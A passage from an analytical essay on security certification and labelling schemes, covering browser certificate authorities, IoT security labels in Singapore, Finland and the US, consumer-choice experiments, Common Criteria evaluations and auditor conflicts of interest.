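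Data exchange improved slowly. Holmgren, Patel and Adler-Milstein found in *Progress in Interoperability* (2017) that only about 30 per cent of hospitals in 2015 could find, send and receive records electronically and integrate them into their systems. Certification tested whether a product could produce a file in the right format, but it could not make hospitals willing to share records with competitors or vendors willing to help customers leave. In 2016 Congress banned unreasonable obstruction of data exchange and required vendors to test certified products in real use. By 2023 about 70 per cent of hospitals did all four at least sometimes.

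Classen and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, tested hospitals' systems with simulated prescriptions that could injure or kill a patient. The systems caught 54 per cent of the problems in 2009 and 66 per cent in 2018. That is progress, but a third of the dangerous orders still went through years after certified systems had become nearly universal. The test covered each system as the hospital had set it up, including which warnings were switched on or off, so a certificate for the vendor's product is weak evidence of how safe the version on the ward is.

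### Two kinds of gatekeeper

Both schemes were widely adopted, unlike those in Utah and Malta, because each had a gatekeeper that made certificates worth having. The gatekeepers had different reasons to care whether the certificates were accurate.

Attackers who use false certificates deceive a browser's users, and the browser's maker may lose those users if it keeps trusting a bad certificate authority. In 2011 the false certificates named Google's and Mozilla's own sites. Medicare also loses money when poor software harms patients, because it pays for their treatment, but the cost is spread over thousands of hospitals and can rarely be traced to a product. A payment clerk could see that a doctor's software was certified, but not that it had missed a drug interaction.

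Incentives are only part of the explanation. It is easy to prove that a website certificate is false, as Wayne did with eight signatures, whereas experts can argue for years over whether a confusing screen contributed to a patient's death. A website can also often install a new certificate in minutes, but a hospital may need years and many millions of dollars to change its record system. Even a health department as vigilant as Mozilla would have struggled to withdraw a major product quickly. Browser makers face the same problem when an authority's customers cannot switch, as when the Dutch government asked for more time in 2011.

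### Who checks the browser makers?

Browsers can enforce certification effectively because they can reject certificates, but this power also worries people. IJzinga and Vlug noted that Dutch officials realised how much they depended on American browser makers only when those companies were about to disable DigiNotar's certificates. Google reserves many decisions to its "sole discretion" and also runs its own certification authority, which competes with the authorities it judges.

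Browsers also use this power for reasons other than punishing failures. In *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), DigiCert told customers that Chrome would drop three of its roots on 1 July 2026 because Google now wants roots that serve only websites, though DigiCert had not lost anyone's key. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), Google announced the removal of Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock based on a broader judgement about their reliability. Competition between browsers does little to protect an authority, since rejection by Chrome alone is enough to drive its customers away.

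Google faces some restraints, though none amounts to an independent appeal. It cannot grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements, although it can add stricter rules. Incident reports are public, so outsiders can compare how it treats different authorities. It usually continues to accept certificates issued before a cut-off date, which gives websites time to move. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* also invites comments on future rules and mentions an earlier proposal that such comments shaped.

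The European Union has limited browser makers' discretion by law. The 2024 revision of eIDAS requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates from government-supervised providers. Hundreds of security researchers objected that this could force browser makers to trust a certificate authority they considered unsafe. Under the final text, a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach can take precautionary measures against particular certificates, but it must notify the authorities.

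Public supervision is more accountable in principle, but DigiNotar's public supervisor ended the company's registration about two weeks after Mozilla acted. A sensible compromise would let browser makers block a dangerous authority at once, with an independent review afterwards. For rules unrelated to emergencies, such as the number of roots a company may have, the review could come first.

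## Security labels for connected devices: uptake and effect on buyers

A security label on a household device usually has no gatekeeper like the browser makers or Medicare, which acted on certificates for millions of people who never looked at one. Shoppers have to notice the label, understand it and choose a different product because of it.

Governments started these labels partly because insecure devices harm people who don't own them. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over home routers and internet cameras and used them to flood other computers with traffic. The attack left much of the internet inaccessible on the American east coast, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (IoT, the Internet of Things, means everyday objects with an internet connection). The owner of a hijacked camera may never notice, so has little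 reason to pay for a more secure one.

### What the stars certify

Many schemes are based on EN 303 645, a standard for consumer devices that the European standards body ETSI published in 2020. It has thirteen groups of security provisions. The best known provision forbids default passwords shared by every unit, the weakness that Mirai exploited. Others require the maker to give researchers a way to report flaws, keep the software updated and protect data sent over the network. Most provisions specify a result and let the maker choose the method. For example, a lock can ship with a unique password or require the owner to set one.

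Singapore's scheme began in 2020 and has four levels, shown on the label as one to four asterisks. To get Level 1, the maker of a door lock that opens by phone, for example, declares that the lock meets baseline requirements such as the ban on shared passwords. At Level 2 the maker must also show that it considered security throughout design and development, for instance by working out how a burglar might attack the lock. At Level 3 laboratory staff examine the finished software for known weaknesses, and at Level 4 they also try to hack the lock.

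Extra asterisks on a label mostly reflect extra checking. A Level 1 lock could be as hard to break into as a Level 4 lock, but nobody outside the company has tested this. In the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's register, the Level 1 entry *Singtel Mesh Router* lists no laboratory, while the Level 2 entry *ASUS GS-BE18000* (2026) lists SGS Brightsight. Both labels last three years. A Level 1 label is therefore close to self-declaration, although a government agency issues it.

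### How much of Singapore's uptake is voluntary?

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had received applications for more than 1,000 products by March 2026, according to its *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026). Malta's blockchain certificate seems to have attracted far less interest. But Wi-Fi routers, which the Singapore scheme covered from the start, need at least a Level 1 label to be sold in the country. The government plans to raise this minimum to Level 2, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to mandate higher cybersecurity standards for residential routers by 2027* (2026), and CAICT's *Singapore* gives the deadline as the end of 2027.

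The number of routers among the labelled products would show how much of the uptake is compulsory. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS Full Product List* had 897 entries in November 2026. Nine of the ten newest were routers or mesh systems (sets of linked routers), and the other was a smart home hub. In February, the ten newest entries in the agency's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* product list were all routers, nine of them from ASUS.

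The two samples suggest that routers, for which labels are compulsory, have dominated recent registrations, but they are too small to estimate the compulsory share of all 897 labels. Nineteen of the twenty entries are routers, but companies register products in batches and ASUS alone accounts for fourteen entries, so the twenty reflect only a handful of independent decisions. A lighting company might have registered thirty bulbs in a single week of some other month.

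The list also can't show how fast the scheme is growing. It had 516 entries in February, but the November version includes archived products, so some of the increase may be old labels. The list doesn't show how many unlabelled cameras and locks are on sale either.

More encouragingly for the voluntary part of the scheme, seventeen of the nineteen routers had a higher level than the law required. Nine of those got their labels in February, before the government announced the new minimum. ASUS may have known about the minimum in advance, or it may have thought a second asterisk was worth having. Either way, most of this evidence comes from one company's decision.

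### Why Finland closed its label

Finland introduced its label in 2019, the first in Europe. Kaye's *Finland becomes the first European country to certify safe smart devices* reports that the label's criteria came from EN 303 645. Before the launch, the National Cyber Security Centre Finland found that two in three Finns thought it very important to have clear information about a device's security. In 2021 nearly 45 per cent of respondents told Traficom, the transport and communications agency that ran the scheme, that a label would affect what they bought. Traficom also wanted many more labelled products, and allowed commercial firms to do the device inspections that its own staff had done until then.

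Finland's cybersecurity label ended on 31 July 2025. The next day, as Traficom had announced, new EU security requirements took effect for wireless devices that connect to the internet. The timing strongly suggests that the EU rules were the reason. Avnet Silica's *Cybersecurity Labeling in Finland* reports that Traficom specialist Saana Seppänen had already said an EU-wide approach might force the label to wind down. It also mentions consumer advocates who thought every product on sale should be secure enough to make labels unnecessary.

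A label for basic security loses its value when the law requires basic security in every product. In the lock example, B falls towards zero because customers expect any lock in the shop to have the basic protections. But EU law did not force Finland to end its label. Germany is subject to the same rules, and Singapore still recognises the German label. A country could also keep a label for products that go well beyond the legal minimum, as Singapore does with its upper levels.

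Utah repealed a legal privilege that hardly anyone used, whereas Finland closed its labelling scheme as security duties spread from labelled products to nearly the whole market. The surveys of buying intentions can't establish whether the label changed what Finns bought.

### America's mark without products

The United States announced a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in July 2023, but no products carry it yet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, runs the scheme. Under rules that took effect in August 2024, a lead administrator is responsible for developing standards and tests. Other label administrators process makers' applications, and laboratories test the products.

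UL Solutions, the first lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, attributes this partly to FCC chairman Brendan Carr's concerns about the company's ties to China. In April 2026 the FCC appointed the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit certification body, to replace it, according to the agency's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). FCC staff were still reviewing UL's recommendations at the time.

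Two more label administrators received conditional approval in August. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026), they cannot accept applications from makers until they have full approval. Before that, the FCC must adopt the security standards and test procedures, and each administrator must then gain accreditation for the scheme and sign an agreement on the use of the trademark. At the end of October the security requirements, the tests and the public register of products were still unsettled, so no product can properly carry the mark yet.

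In November the FCC sought comments on the label's design, its renewal and checks on products after sale (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who now leads the rollout, hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The FCC's forecast is late 2027 (Collins, 2026, *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*), which would be more than four years after the announcement.

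The dispute over UL explains some of that delay, but the programme was already more than two years old when UL withdrew. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *FCC Proposes Overly Complex IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program* records an industry coalition's early warning that the design was complex, costly and untested. The complaint about complexity looks justified, because several kinds of organisation must be ready before the first product can get a label.

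American shoppers will see a mark that a product either has or lacks, with a code they can scan for details. Laboratories will test the phone app and cloud services as well as the device. This matters for a connected door lock, because an intruder who breaks into the maker's server may be able to open the door without touching the lock.

Makers have to decide whether the mark is worth the expense and legal risk. The FCC has committed no public money to running the scheme, and the label administrators must share the lead administrator's costs, which they will presumably recover through fees. Displaying the mark is also a public statement about a product's security. The FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits under state law, so a customer whose lock fails could still sue. Utah, by contrast, had limited the liability of its licensed authorities, though that did not bring them customers.

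Government purchasing could create demand. An order President Biden signed in January 2025 required federal contractors to buy devices with the mark by 2027, according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber label program could expand past consumer goods, FCC Commissioner Simington predicts*. Simington, then a commissioner, wondered whether the Trump administration would keep that date. If the first labelled products arrive only in late 2027, contractors will have no labelled devices to buy for most of that year.

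### What one country's label is worth in another

A company that sells the same camera in several countries would rather not prove the camera's security separately in each. Under *mutual recognition*, one country's label counts, wholly or partly, in another. Singapore has made more of these arrangements than most countries, and their terms show how the national schemes compare.

| Partner | What Singapore accepts | What the partner accepts |
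|---|---|---|
| Germany | The IT Security Label, as Level 2 | Level 2 and above |
| Japan | The lowest JC-STAR label, for a simplified Level 1 application | Any level, for a simplified application for the lowest JC-STAR label |
| South Korea | The middle of three grades and above, as Level 3 | Level 3 and above, as the middle grade |
| United Kingdom | Compliance with its device security law, for a simplified Level 1 application | Any level, as compliance with that law |

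Suppose a camera maker pays €30,000 in fees and staff time to pass Singapore's Level 3 tests, and South Korea's tests would cost the same. If the second application costs only €2,000 once Korean officials accept the Singaporean label, the company saves €28,000, or €2.80 per camera across 10,000 cameras. The company can also start selling labelled cameras in Korea sooner, which may matter more for a product that rivals will overtake in a year.

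South Korea requires laboratory testing even for its lowest grade, so a company whose foreign label is recognized there can skip that testing. Germany's label and Japan's lowest one rely on the maker's own declaration, so recognition in those countries mostly saves paperwork.

The Japanese arrangement, which began in June 2026, still requires extra evidence, because the two schemes cover the same kinds of product at roughly the same level but have noticeably different requirements. A camera with a Singaporean label needs extra evidence on nine Japanese requirements. A camera with the Japanese label needs it on only one Singaporean provision, about secure software updates, although home gateways must satisfy five more.

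These are separate agreements between pairs of countries, so a label recognised in one country is not automatically recognised by that country's other partners. A German label counts as Level 2 in Singapore, one level below what South Korea accepts. Connecting five countries directly would take ten agreements, and each lasts only as long as both schemes do. Singapore's agreement with Finland, which treated the Finnish label as equal to Level 3 and let makers apply for both labels at once, ended when the Finnish scheme did.

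Singapore also signed an agreement in March 2024 with the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an international industry group that issues its own security label. Such an agreement could spare manufacturers the need for many national agreements, if governments trust the industry's tests.

### Which labels people choose

Recognition lowers the cost of a label, but a maker also needs to benefit from it. Researchers have tried to measure that benefit by asking people to choose between devices with and without labels.

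*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) analysed the choices of 2,918 British adults from an online panel. Each participant considered two of four kinds of device: a security camera, a smart TV, a thermostat or a wearable such as a fitness band. On each of twenty screens, the participant chose one of three products or none. The products differed in price, features (standard or premium) and whether they carried a security label. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about the label.

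Each participant was assigned one of seven versions of the label. Three showed a grade on a scale from A to G, like the labels on European fridges. One was a plain seal of approval. The other three gave information about the device, such as how long the maker would support it and whether it shared personal data with other companies.

The results are *odds ratios*. If two products are otherwise identical, the odds of choosing either are even. A label with an odds ratio of 3 changes them to three to one, so about 75 per cent of people would choose the labelled product. Converting the study's averages in this way gives rough shares:

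| Label | Odds ratio | Share choosing the labelled device |
|---|---|---|
| Information: long support, no data sharing, security icon | 5.46 | 85% |
| Information: long support, no data sharing | 5.21 | 84% |
| Grade A | 3.56 | 78% |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 | 76% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 69% |
| Information: short support, data sharing | 2.09 | 68% |
| Grade G | 0.84 | 46% |

Premium features had an odds ratio of 11.8, so they usually mattered more than security. But the two best information labels had an effect close to that of premium features for every device except the TV.

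The same model also gives a monetary value for each label. On average, a one-unit rise in price multiplied the odds by 0.95. If the unit is a pound, a £22 rise multiplies the odds by 0.95²², or about 0.32, which almost exactly cancels the seal's factor of 3.09, so the seal would be worth about £22. This calculation mixes four very different products, so it only illustrates the method. In separate estimates for each device, most labels were worth between 27 and 63 per cent as much as premium features, which were worth £48 on a camera and £148 on a TV.

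The lower half of the table is more worrying, because even a label that disclosed short support and data sharing roughly doubled the odds that someone would choose the product, as did a mediocre D grade. Each participant saw only one version of the label, next to products without any, and many seem to have taken the presence of a label as a good sign. In a shop where every camera had a grade, a D beside an A would presumably look much worse. Under a voluntary scheme with few labelled products, however, a product with a weak label could win customers from unlabelled rivals that are no less secure.

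Participants did not think that labels made devices immune to hacking. Those who saw an A grade put the chance that someone could hack the product at 43 per cent on average, compared with 63 per cent for those who saw a G. Nobody knows the true chance, so participants may still have trusted the labels too much.

### Promising updates instead of passing tests

*Security Update Labels* (Morgner, Mai and colleagues, 2019) proposed a label that requires no laboratory testing. The maker would print the date until which it guarantees security updates and the number of days within which it will fix a reported flaw. A maker that made no such promises would have to say so on the label. The paper argues that certificates can mislead buyers, who may assume the whole product has been tested when the certificate covers only part of it.

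Their proposal resembles the guarantee in Akerlof's account of used cars. Buyers can't inspect the software, but they can compare dates and claim compensation if the maker breaks its promise. The label doesn't show how secure the device is when it is bought, and the researchers acknowledge that a maker might spend less on security before launch because it can fix flaws later. They expect damage to the brand to discourage this, which seems optimistic for the cheapest products, since few buyers remember their brands.

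More than 1,400 people took part in the experiment, a *conjoint analysis*, which infers from repeated choices how much each feature matters. The length of guaranteed updates accounted for 31 per cent of the choice for a product people regarded as risky and 20 per cent for one they regarded as safe. For the risky product, it was at least twice as important as any other feature. Participants also preferred a promise of repairs within ten days to one within thirty.

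Each percentage is a feature's share of the total difference that all the features can make to a product's appeal. Suppose that going from no guaranteed updates to the longest guarantee adds 3 points to a product's appeal, and that the best-to-worst differences for all its other features add up to 7. Updates then have an importance of 3/10, or 30 per cent. This does not mean that 30 per cent of buyers choose on updates alone, and the figure would have been lower if prices in the experiment had varied more widely.

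### When participants expect to pay

People in these experiments spend imaginary money, so they tend to overstate how much they would pay. Johnson and colleagues warned their participants about this beforehand, but a warning can't make a hypothetical purchase feel like spending real money.

A research group designed a detailed label for connected devices after questioning 22 specialists in three rounds and interviewing 15 consumers about what it should contain (*Ask the Experts*, 2020). In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues from the same group tried to make the choice feel real by telling 180 Americans that a well-known manufacturer was about to release a $60 smart speaker or smoke detector, and that participants would receive a discount coupon for it.

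A participant might first choose between a $35 coupon for a version without security updates and a $35 coupon for one with automatic updates. The coupon for the version with updates then shrank in steps of $5, down to $10. Someone who still chose the updates with a $20 coupon, but not with a $15 one, was willing to give up at least $15 but less than $20 for them. The researchers promised to pick one of these choices at random and give participants the coupon they had chosen, so anyone who exaggerated how much they valued the updates risked getting a worse deal.

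In the statistical model, people valued automatic updates at about $12 more than no updates (95 per cent range $7 to $17), which is a fifth of the device's price. They valued a password at about $13 more than no access control. Requiring a second proof of identity on top of the password added no measurable value, mainly because people found it a nuisance.

Neither device existed. The researchers later explained the deception and paid each participant $10. Participants believed that the coupon was real, which makes these figures more credible than those from an imaginary purchase, but they gave up part of a discount rather than spending their own money. They had also already expressed interest in buying such devices.

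Sixty per cent of participants gave a wrong definition of "no access control", and almost all of those took it to mean that the manufacturer could not control the device. More than half misread identifiable cloud storage, often supposing that only they could log in to see their data. The researchers gave participants the correct definitions before asking about money. Shoppers would not have those definitions, so they might respond less strongly to a real label, or in the wrong direction.

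The last part of the study tested complete labels on 50 of the participants. They would pay significantly more for a device with no security information than for one whose label revealed risky practices. They assumed the unlabelled device was much like others on the market.

When buyers assume that an unlabelled product has average security, a maker with below-average security does better to disclose nothing. If buyers assumed the worst instead, any maker that was better than the worst would gain by revealing its practices, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. Emami-Naeini said in Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) that companies could game a voluntary label by opting out, and recommended making it compulsory.

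This result seems to contradict the British experiment, in which even a label listing poor features did better than no label. The labels may explain the difference. The British one listed short support and data sharing, and participants had no better label to compare it with. The American one combined the least protective practices in all five categories, and participants had also seen the most protective version. The two experiments suggest that buyers respond badly to a label only when the poor practices it describes are obvious.

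More information does not necessarily help buyers. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, asked 500 people to choose light bulbs, cameras and thermostats with the help of four label designs. Participants at first thought the more detailed labels would serve them better, but moved towards simpler ones after using the labels to compare products. This favours something like the American design, which has a plain mark on the box and details available by scanning a code. But buyers cannot tell from a plain mark which of two labelled cameras will receive updates for longer.

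### From the experiment to the shop

Everyone in an experiment is shown the label, but shoppers may not notice it. Suppose two identical cameras share 20,000 buyers equally, each sale earns the maker €20, and one maker adds a label. If every buyer notices it and responds as in the British experiment, the labelled camera sells 15,200 units instead of 10,000 and earns its maker an extra €104,000, which would pay for a thorough laboratory test. If only one buyer in ten notices it, the camera gains 520 sales, worth €10,400, which might not cover the fees.

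The maker also could not add £22 or $12 to the price, because buyers who had not noticed the label would see only a more expensive camera. The average value that participants place on security is therefore a poor guide to B, which depends on how many customers notice the label and whether the maker can charge them more.

Real sales are better evidence than the interest people express in experiments. Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, compared device sales with the security and privacy information available to buyers. They found higher sales for affordable devices that offered security and privacy and presented the relevant information at the point of purchase, but they could not establish the cause. A company that explains its security well may also make better products or advertise more. Still, the result suggests that at least some of the interest seen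 in experiments carries over to actual purchases.

A stronger test would be to place a label on randomly chosen products in an online shop and compare their sales with the rest. Singapore has enough labelled products for a retailer there to try this. The retailer would have to use cameras or lights, because every router on sale there already has a label.

### Are labelled devices harder to break into?

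There appears to be little direct evidence on whether attackers succeed less often against labelled devices in people's homes. The experiments on buyers measured preferences, and the registers record which products met a scheme's requirements.

There are good technical reasons to expect some benefit. Mirai spread by trying a short list of common factory passwords, so a device without one of those passwords is immune to that method. Prompt updates close holes that attackers already know about. A Level 4 test may find faults that the maker missed. But attackers change their methods and look for flaws that no requirement covers.

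Comparing how often labelled and unlabelled cameras are hacked would not show whether the label improves security because, as with ISO 14001, the better firms may be the ones that apply. Singapore's router rule avoids much of this problem because it applies to all makers. Researchers could measure the share of home routers that attackers control before and after the minimum rises to Level 2, and compare the change with that in a similar country whose rules stay the same. They would need to count the routers people use, many of which are years old, and start collecting the figures before the end of 2027.

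## Who tests the product, who pays, and what happens after an update

For a Level 4 label in Singapore, laboratory staff try to hack the device. A buyer who relies on the label also needs to know which parts they attacked, whether they had any reason to be lenient with the maker, and whether the device still runs the software they tested. Security evaluators have dealt with these problems longest under the *Common Criteria*, an international framework that dates from around 2000 and covers almost any IT product, from passport chips to operating systems.

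### From security target to certificate

Suppose a firewall maker wants to sell a ministry its devices, which filter the traffic entering an office network. The company begins by writing a *security target*, a document that describes which parts of the product the laboratory will examine, which threats the firewall should resist, which security functions it has, and how thoroughly the laboratory must check them.

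The company usually starts from a *protection profile*, a template for one class of product. Several organisations usually write each profile together. A profile for firewalls lists the functions that every firewall should have, so a ministry that asks for products that conform to a named profile can compare rival products. The framework is technology-neutral and the profiles are technology-specific. Koops recommended a similar division between statutes and the concrete rules beneath them.

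An accredited laboratory then studies the design documents and how the company develops its software, tests the security functions and looks for weaknesses. A certification body reviews the laboratory's findings and, if satisfied, issues a certificate and publishes a report. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the process costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years.

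The certificate usually carries an *evaluation assurance level*, from 1 to 7. As with Singapore's asterisks, a higher level means more checking, not more security functions. Each level combines separate requirements, such as those for test coverage and the search for weaknesses. That search has its own scale from 1 to 5. At level 1, the laboratory looks mainly for publicly known flaws, and at level 5 it attacks the product as a highly skilled and well-equipped intruder would.

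A level 4 certificate from one country does not always count as level 4 in another. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page, the international recognition agreement covers levels 1 and 2, plus higher levels for products that follow certain jointly developed profiles. If a firewall has a level 4 certificate but follows no such profile, other countries treat it as level 2.

### What the company can leave out

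A firewall maker that doubts its product can withstand some kind of attack may be able to exclude that attack from the security target. Janovsky and colleagues mention a network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection, where most buyers would expect trouble. Similarly, the evaluation of a version of Windows that passed at level 4 in the early 2000s assumed well-managed users with no hostile intentions.

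These assumptions are public, but someone comparing cameras would have to read a long technical report to find them. A demanding protection profile is the best safeguard because it takes some of these choices away from the maker.

Certificates can also fail when someone combines certified parts. The makers of one certified smart card used a certified cryptographic library that had a secure set of functions and a fast set. According to the library's security target, the fast set had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. The card's developers apparently used the fast functions by mistake, and researchers later showed that they could recover its private key from tiny differences in how long the card took to sign.

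### Who buys certified products

Chips and smart cards account for 32.8 per cent of all certificates and network devices for 13.9 per cent, according to the *Common Criteria* page on sec-certs, the website where Janovsky and colleagues update their data. The economics favour chips because the cost of an evaluation can be spread over more units. A $300,000 evaluation adds $300 to the price of each firewall if the company sells 1,000, but only three cents to each of 10 million passport chips.

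Governments create much of the demand. They buy passports and identity cards, and European law requires an approved device for qualified signatures. American agencies may generally buy commercial security products for national-security systems only if they have passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

Uptake has been steady but small. The *Common Criteria Statistics Report for 2022* (2023), by the Spanish laboratory jtsec, counted 399 new certificates in 2021 and 370 in 2022, the first fall in five years. Suggested reasons included cost, time and a shortage of laboratory capacity. jtsec also noted competition from cheaper schemes. It had started 60 evaluations under LINCE, a lighter Spanish method, but only three under the Common Criteria. Janovsky and colleagues found 5,356 certificates for their study, 1,631 of them still active. By August 2026 sec-certs had 6,788, so companies have probably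 continued to obtain several hundred a year.

In Europe the framework now operates under EU law. The EUCC, the European Common Criteria-based scheme, replaces national schemes that recognised one another's certificates under an older agreement. Those schemes lost the right to issue new certificates at the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*. The EUCC has two levels. "Substantial" corresponds to steps 1 and 2 of the five-step scale for the search for weaknesses, and "high" to steps 3 to 5 (Viou, 2026). Buyers can now see from the level's name roughly how hard the laboratory tried to break the product, which the old seven levels showed less directly.

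ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* register contained 74 certificates in August 2026, many of them for smart cards and chips. It is too early to judge the scheme by this number, because companies with a valid national certificate have little reason to apply for an EU one until the national one expires.

### When the maker pays the laboratory

The firewall company chooses its laboratory and pays the bill, so the laboratory's income depends on the companies it is supposed to judge. Suppose the laboratory charges €200,000 per evaluation and expects four more from this client over the next decade. If it fails the firewall, it may lose €800,000 of future work. If it passes a bad firewall and someone finds out, it may lose its accreditation and €20 million of business. At a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss from leniency is €200,000, less than the €800,000 of work at risk,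 so the laboratory has a financial incentive to be lenient. That incentive disappears at a 20 per cent chance, when the expected loss is €4 million.

Janovsky and colleagues regard the conflict of interest as serious. They point out that laboratories keep their methods and detailed results confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Most laboratory staff presumably care about doing the job properly, and the certification body reads their report, but the EUCC has not removed the problem. For example, atsec runs a certification body that has approved two laboratories in the same group, one in Sweden and one in Germany. Those laboratories also need accreditation and authorisation in their own countries, but the company's staff work on both sides of a review that is meant to be independent.

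There is little direct evidence that software testing laboratories are lenient. The clearest study of an assessor with similar incentives concerns privacy seals, the small logos that websites displayed to reassure customers. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the member lists of two seal programmes, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with about half a million popular websites. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs the site offered to check them for spyware.

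| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. Here, about 1.7 in every thousand trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 3.8 in every thousand untrustworthy ones. A customer who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

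Sites that offer downloads or ask for email addresses have more ways to fail the tests, and their owners may also be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison among only these sites, and TRUSTe's members still did worse. Three bad sites out of 287 is too few to show that BBBOnLine's members were better than average, and their advantage did not appear among the more complex sites.

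TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves and earned a fee only when it certified them. By its own account, it had revoked two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, an organisation that handles complaints about businesses. This made BBBOnLine slow, and it had a backlog. It issued only 631 certificates and later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

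TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures. A programme can turn away the worst applicants and improve the rest, yet still have worse-than-average members if dubious sites are especially likely to apply. TRUSTe could more fairly have objected that its rules concerned privacy policies, so a site that disclosed its junk mail might have complied. Edelman, who served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that customers took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

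### Auditors who reported what they measured

Edelman's study shows that a scheme with poor incentives had poor results, but it does not show whether better incentives would have changed those results. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested the effect of better incentives directly.

Since 1996 Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year to measure emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under safeguards that looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing the licence for a false report. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors evidently saved money by skipping some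 measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned it to about half of the 473 plants in two regions that had to be audited. Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy: the most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

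Under the old rules, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules made such false readings 80 per cent less likely. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest auditors.

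About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also had lower emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money and invent the readings. Checks help less if plants can still choose auditors known for leniency, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

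### Checking a laboratory's work

Firewall laboratories, like auditors in Gujarat, are chosen and paid by the companies they examine. In both cases, a bad report costs the company money, and licensing has not been enough to guarantee honesty. Central payment would be easy to copy. The firewall company could pay a fixed fee to the certification body, which would then appoint a laboratory.

Assigning laboratories at random would be harder, because few have the equipment to attack a smart-card chip, and a new team would need weeks to understand the design. A certification body could still choose at random among the laboratories qualified for each type of product. Companies would lose the efficiency of working with staff who already know their products, but that familiarity is also how laboratories and companies become too comfortable with each other.

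The back-checks are the hardest part to transfer. A second engineer who measures smoke from the same chimney should get a similar number, so a large difference suggests that someone cheated or was careless. But two honest laboratories that examine the same firewall may find different flaws, and comparing their results won't reveal a flaw that both missed. A certification body could instead plant known faults in a few products before sending them to laboratories, then count how many each laboratory found. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which a supervisor secretly changes something to see whether the agent reports it. This would be expensive, and developers would have to be very careful to keep planted faults from reaching customers, but it would measure how well each laboratory finds faults, which its paperwork can't show.

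Even honest reports would not solve the problem of the network camera, because a company that writes its own security target partly decides what the laboratory looks for. In Gujarat, the regulator decided which pollutants auditors had to measure. A polluting plant there could also lose its electricity supply as a penalty, while a firewall company whose product fails can often still sell it to private customers without a certificate.

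### The certified version and the safer one

Suppose the firewall passes and the ministry installs version 5.0. A researcher then discovers that a specially constructed message lets an intruder take control of the firewall. The company releases version 5.0.1 within a week. The certificate covers only version 5.0, so the ministry can either keep a certified firewall that attackers know how to break into or install a safer one without a certificate.

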